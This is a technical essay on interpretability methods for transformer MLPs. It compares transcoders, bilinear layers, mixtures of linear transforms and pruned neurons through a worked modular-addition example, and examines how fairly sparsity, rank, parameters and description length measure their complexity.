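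It is also unclear how few neurons are enough. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, while the number grew about twentyfold. The largest has 21,504 neurons per MLP, so it needed about 4,600 per layer on every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only 32 to 128, so their pruned layers depend heavily on the learned correction.

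### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

A different way to simplify an MLP without training new features is to make its connections sparse. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. For an input h, written as a row vector,

hW ≈ hAB = Σ_i (h · A_i) B_i

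where A_i is column i of A and B_i is row i of B. Each unit i reads from a few coordinates of the input and writes to a few coordinates of the output. A fitting procedure minimizes the average error on a small sample of the model's activations while limiting the total number of nonzero entries. The units have no threshold, so all of them can act on every token, and the MLP's own nonlinearity stays in place.

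Yan and colleagues replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and several Qwen models. The replacements matched transcoders' effect on the language-modeling loss with less than 1% of the training data. Circuits built from them also needed fewer units and connections to reproduce the model's behavior on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun.

But the comparison favors this method in two ways. The method only has to approximate a fixed linear map, while a transcoder also has to approximate the nonlinear step. Counting connections also penalizes transcoders heavily. In GPT-2 small, a transcoder feature normally reads from all 768 coordinates and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 connections even if its label is simple. The few coordinates that a sparse unit uses may have no simple meaning, like the coordinates that an MxD expert rescales.

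### Edges between neurons

An attribution graph can use neurons as its nodes. Suppose an earlier neuron s adds a_s d_s to the residual stream, and a later neuron t has readings g and u. With attention and normalization frozen, an analyst can also freeze the ratio σ(g)/g and divide the credit for the product with the half rule:

edge(s → t) = ½ a_s [ σ(g) (w_up · d_s) + u (σ(g)/g) (w_gate · d_s) ]

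Here w_up and w_gate are the reading directions of t. If g is large and u is close to it, the edge is approximately

½ a_s g × (w_up + w_gate) · d_s

The sum in parentheses is the effective encoder, so the dot product depends only on the weights, as in a transcoder. But the edge still grows with g. For example, if a_s is 2 and the dot product is 0.4, the edge is 2.4 when g and u are both 6, and 4.8 when they are both 12. When g and u differ in size, the direction of the effective encoder also changes.

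A graph that keeps every neuron needs no error nodes for the MLPs and has a replacement score of 1, but it is far too large to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, while TopK transcoders did not.

Neuron graphs can still lead to useful interventions. In Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to find 41 neurons linked to expressions of distress, which the model often produced after a user repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. Reversing and enlarging those neurons' output weights reduced the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31%, without changing the model's scores on two general benchmarks.

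## One computation through every design, and what the comparisons leave unequal

The experiments on these designs used different models, sparsity levels and measures of error, so a reader can't compare their results directly. The differences between the designs are easier to see in a small calculation that several kinds of layer can carry out. This section uses addition modulo 10, with the last digits 36° apart on a circle, as in the MOLT example.

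If the first digit is at the angle α and the second at β, the layer's input and its correct output are

x = (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β)

y = (cos(α + β), sin(α + β))

This is a constructed example, though it resembles the helix on which transformers seem to place numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports such helices in three mid-sized language models. It notes that the models could add linearly instead, and conjectures that they use angles because this is more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues found that some important features for addition, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a description in terms of angles, so the circle is at most one part of how a model adds.

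### The same sum in several layers

Suppose all 100 pairs of digits are equally common. A linear skip path alone then explains nothing. Its best slope for each input coordinate depends on how that coordinate varies with the output, and for cos α and the first output this is

E[cos α · cos(α + β)] = E[cos² α] E[cos β] − E[cos α sin α] E[sin β] = 0

because cos β and sin β both average to zero over the ten digits. The other coordinates give zero in the same way. The best affine map always outputs zero, and its FVU is 1.

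A transcoder can use one feature for each pair of digits. The feature for digits i and j reads along the direction of that pair's own input vector, so its pre-activation is

cos(α − 36°i) + cos(β − 36°j)

This is 2 for the matching pair. If one digit is off by one, it is 1 + cos 36°, or 1.81, and it is lower for every other pair. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.9 therefore leaves one feature active, with an activation of 2. Its decoder is half the correct output vector, so the error is zero.

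If only one feature may be active at a time and the layer has no constant output, 100 features is also the minimum. If a single feature fired for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the parallelogram constraint means it would also have to fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, where it would write the wrong answer.

A bilinear layer can use the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

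sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

These contain four products, so four units are enough. Three are enough if each unit can multiply one coordinate by a sum or difference of two others: cos β (cos α + sin α), cos α (sin β − cos β) and sin α (cos β + sin β). The first minus the third gives the cosine, and the first plus the second gives the sine. A GLU can compute each product exactly with two neurons. For both Swish and GELU, σ(p) − σ(−p) = p, so σ(p)q − σ(−p)q = pq. The original MLP in this example could therefore consist of eight ordinary neurons, two for each of the four products.

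Gated transforms can use the ten rotations from the MOLT example. The gate for digit j reads cos(β − 36°j), which is 1 for a match and at most 0.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, only the matching gate opens, and its rank-2 matrix turns the first digit's point by 36°j:

R_j v = v₁ (cos 36°j, sin 36°j) + v₂ (−sin 36°j, cos 36°j)

Here v is the pair (cos α, sin α). The two terms on the right are rank-one maps, so a layer of rank-one experts can use them as separate units with the same gate. That makes 20 units, and the two with the highest gate values are active.

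| Layer | Units | Active units | Active rank | Weights | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 100 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 0.71 |
| Bilinear layer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Gated rotations | 10 | 1 | 2 | 160 | 0.87 |
| Rank-one experts | 20 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 0.87 |

The weights leave out thresholds, and the last column compares each layer's derivatives with those of the exact formula. The transcoder's 0.71 is the highest score any rank-one matrix can reach here, but it is misleading. If the first digit's point moves slightly along the circle, the correct output moves by the same angle. But the active feature's reading is at its maximum, so to first order its output doesn't change. The feature responds only when a point moves toward or away from the center, which never happens with real digits.

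### A pair missing from the training data

All four layers have zero error on the 100 pairs, so we can distinguish them only by testing other inputs. Suppose the training data never included 6 + 9. The transcoder would have no feature for that pair, and the closest features would reach only 1.81, below the threshold, so the output would be zero. The gated layer would still output 5, because it could learn the rotation for 9 from the other nine first digits. If 9 never appeared as the second digit, the gated layer would fail too, but the bilinear layer would still be correct.

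A simpler layer can be less faithful to the model. If the original MLP had memorized the 100 pairs, the transcoder would match its mechanism, and the bilinear layer would give correct answers on inputs where the model fails. Interventions on the model can help decide between these cases, but the evidence so far is mixed. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

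### The designs side by side

The table covers the designs for real MLPs. Every design requires frozen attention patterns and normalization, and the fifth column lists what else the analyst has to hold fixed.

| Design | Nonlinearity recovered | Limit on Jacobian rank | Reported effect on error | Frozen for linear edges | Trained on a real MLP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | One threshold per feature | L0 | Baseline | Set of active features | Yes |
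| Skip transcoder | Nothing further | Full rank, but the added part never changes | Lower | Set of active features | Yes |
| Sparse bilinear transcoder | Products of two readings | L0 | None reported | One factor of each product | Only without sparsity |
| Quadratic features with ordinary decoders | Products over several directions | L0 | None reported for MLPs | One copy of the input | No |
| Polynomial decoder | Products of feature activations | L0 | None reported for MLPs | One copy of the weighted feature sum | No |
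| MOLT | Products, and a choice of linear map | Active rank | Lower at equal L0 and parameters | Transform gates | Yes, Anthropic's models only |
| MxD | Everything a dense hidden layer can compute | Full rank | Up to ten times lower | Expert gates and all hidden gates | Yes |
| Rank-one linear experts | Products | Number of active experts | None for sgatlin, which imitates no MLP | Expert gates | Only related designs |
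| Jacobian SAEs | All of the MLP's own | Active features on each side | Slightly higher than ordinary SAEs | Slopes of the MLP's neurons | Yes, with the MLP kept in place |
| Encoder with several steps | Several thresholds in a row | L0 | About a fifth lower, in autoencoders | Active set at every step | No |
| Pruned neurons with a correction | Gated products of the neurons kept | L0 | Higher FVU, lower KL divergence | Gate ratios, with the half rule | Yes, using its own neurons |

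Each error entry compares a design with its own baseline, so the entries can't be used to rank the designs. The definitions of error also differ. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* divides the squared error by the squared length of the MLP's output, while FVU divides it by the output's variance. Suppose the output has an average squared length of 10, and 9 of that comes from its mean, leaving a variance of 1. A layer with a squared error of 0.5 then has a relative error of 0.05 but an FVU of 0.5.

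### Equal L0 is not equal complexity

In the circle example, the gated rotations and the rank-one experts compute the same function, but L0 is twice as high for the experts because the two halves of each rotation are counted as separate units. Counting a rank-512 transform this way would raise its L0 from 1 to 512.

This affects the main evidence for MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues compared them with transcoders at equal L0 and equal total parameters. Their transforms have ranks from 32 to 512, so five active transforms have an active rank between 160 and 2,560, while five transcoder features have an active rank of 5. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, like Gemma 3 4B, the five features would use 25,600 weights. The five transforms would use between 832,000 and 13.1 million, and the upper figure is about a sixth of the weights in one of the model's MLPs. Some of the MOLTs' lower error may come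 from more computation per active unit.

Matching active rank instead would be much less favorable to MOLTs, since a transcoder with 47 active features would be compared with a MOLT that has only one active rank-32 transform on a typical token. But active rank is an unreliable measure of how hard a unit is to describe. A matrix that copies 512 dimensions unchanged has rank 512 and is very easy to describe, while a rank-one map between two obscure directions may be impossible to describe. Adding up ranks can also overstate the combined rank when units share weights. In the MxD for Llama 3.2 3B, 32 active experts have a total rank of up to 98,304, although their combined matrix can't exceed rank 3,072.

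### Parameters and description length

Another option is to count parameters. The total measures how much a layer can store, and a fair comparison should hold it equal. The number used on each token is closer to a measure of how much computation the layer does. Boix-Adsera uses active parameters this way to ask how small a part of a mixture can replace a dense MLP. Very small experts do well by this standard. In Schug's largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the parameters in the layers that replace the MLPs. But parameter counts are also a poor guide to how hard a layer is to understand, since an analyst may be able to summarize a transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B in two words even though it has 5,120 weights.

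Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the layer once, plus the bits needed on each token to record which units are active and how strongly. It seems to favor MOLTs. If every weight takes the same number of bits, a transcoder and a MOLT of equal size take equally many bits to write down. But recording which five units are active takes about 84 bits in a transcoder with 310,000 features, and about 53 in a MOLT of the same size, which has about 3,800 transforms.

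But that count leaves out the input. A transcoder's active features and their activations are enough to calculate its output, whereas calculating a MOLT's output takes both its gates and the input that its matrices multiply. In the circle example, choosing one of 100 features takes 6.6 bits and identifies both digits. Choosing one of ten rotations takes 3.3 bits but identifies only the second digit, and the first takes another 3.3. The bilinear layer needs no bits to choose its units and 6.6 to specify its input. The total is the same in all three cases, so the real saving is in the number of weights, which is 600 for the transcoder, 160 for the MOLT and 40 for the bilinear layer.

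The same correction applies to L0, because a MOLT's attribution graph also needs SAE features as nodes. If an SAE has 47 active features and the MOLT has five active transforms, the analyst has 52 things to interpret, plus the SAE features after the layer.

### Counting what a person must understand

The best defense of L0 is that interpretability is for people, and a person's effort depends on how many separate ideas they must keep in mind. Ameisen and colleagues similarly want features that make sense on their own because nobody can think about all of them at once. A transform that maps countries to their capitals could have a rank of several hundred and still be one idea, so it would be wrong to count it as several hundred units just because a transcoder would need that many.

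This defense works only if someone can say what the matrix does. In the circle example, "add 9" completely describes one rotation. An analyst who knows only that a transform is active on Spanish text doesn't yet know what it does, so counting it as one unit makes the comparison too favorable to the MOLT.

L0 doesn't count ideas accurately for transcoders either. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. The researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes", so several active features may represent one idea.

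The size of the finished graph may be a better measure, because the graph is what a person reads. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to the most influential nodes. For one acronym prompt, their default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while lighter pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. A comparison between designs could hold the completeness score fixed and count the nodes, the edges and the distinct transforms that label them. It would still need a separate test of whether people can describe those transforms correctly.

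### What frozen gates hide

Freezing the gates in the circle example gives the 6 all the credit for 6 + 9. The layer could equally have learned ten transforms that read the first digit and rotate the second, with the same error, rank and number of weights. Freezing their gates would give all the credit to the 9. Which solution the layer learns could depend on its random starting weights, so two equally accurate MOLTs could produce opposite graphs for the same sum. The transcoder doesn't have this problem, because each digit contributes 1 to the active feature's reading of 2.

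The frozen graph also makes wrong predictions. If an analyst changes the second digit from 9 to 3, the correct answer changes from 5 to 9, but the layer with frozen gates still outputs 5. An intervention would reveal the error only if the gates were free to change. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed at their original values when they intervene. If an experiment on a MOLT fixed the gates in the same way, its results would agree with the faulty graph.

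A graph that treats attention as a frozen factor can leave out much of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the interesting part, that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to a feature for text following that letter, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct.

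Gates are easier to explain than attention patterns. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions, so the number of possible causes grows with the square of the number of features. A MOLT gate depends on its input along a single direction, so its incoming edges have the same formula as a transcoder feature's. With 940 earlier features and ten active transforms, this adds at most 9,400 edges. In the circle example, the second digit contributes 1 to the open gate and the first contributes nothing, so including the gate's edges restores the missing cause.

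These edges don't fit easily into the usual graph because they lead to a gate, which controls the strength of another edge instead of adding to a node. The completeness and replacement scores add up influence along paths between nodes, so they leave out the gate's causes. Suppose error nodes supply 70% of the reading that opens a gate, while labeled features supply all of the matrix's input. The path through that transform would count as fully explained, even though the reason the gate opened is mostly unknown.

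The graph also leaves out any transform whose gate stays closed, because it contributes nothing, even if the important event was that something kept the gate closed. Transcoders have the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for familiar names that suppress features for being unable to answer, and an ordinary graph doesn't show the suppressed features. With transforms, more can go missing, because one closed gate can remove a whole matrix.

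### Smaller error nodes and larger matrices

Lower error improves an attribution graph's scores whether or not anyone understands the layer that produced it. Suppose 60% of the influence on some target comes through a transcoder's labeled features and 40% comes from error nodes. A MOLT reduces the error nodes' share to 10%, and the other 90% comes through its transforms. If analysts can describe the matrices that carry 50% of the influence, but know only when the matrices that carry the other 40% are active, the explained share falls from 60% to 50% while the target's completeness score rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

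In the extreme case, a mixture of decoders copies the whole MLP using a single expert that is always on. In the circle example, all of the addition would then happen in its eight dense hidden neurons, and the expert's label would be unrelated to the addition.

An unexplained matrix is still more useful than an error node, because an analyst can trace its inputs and test it on other prompts. The analyst could also divide a graph's influence into three shares instead of two: influence through units whose effects someone has described, through units with only a label for when they act, and from error nodes. Transcoder features would need the same scrutiny, since Ameisen and colleagues note that their labels are often too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.
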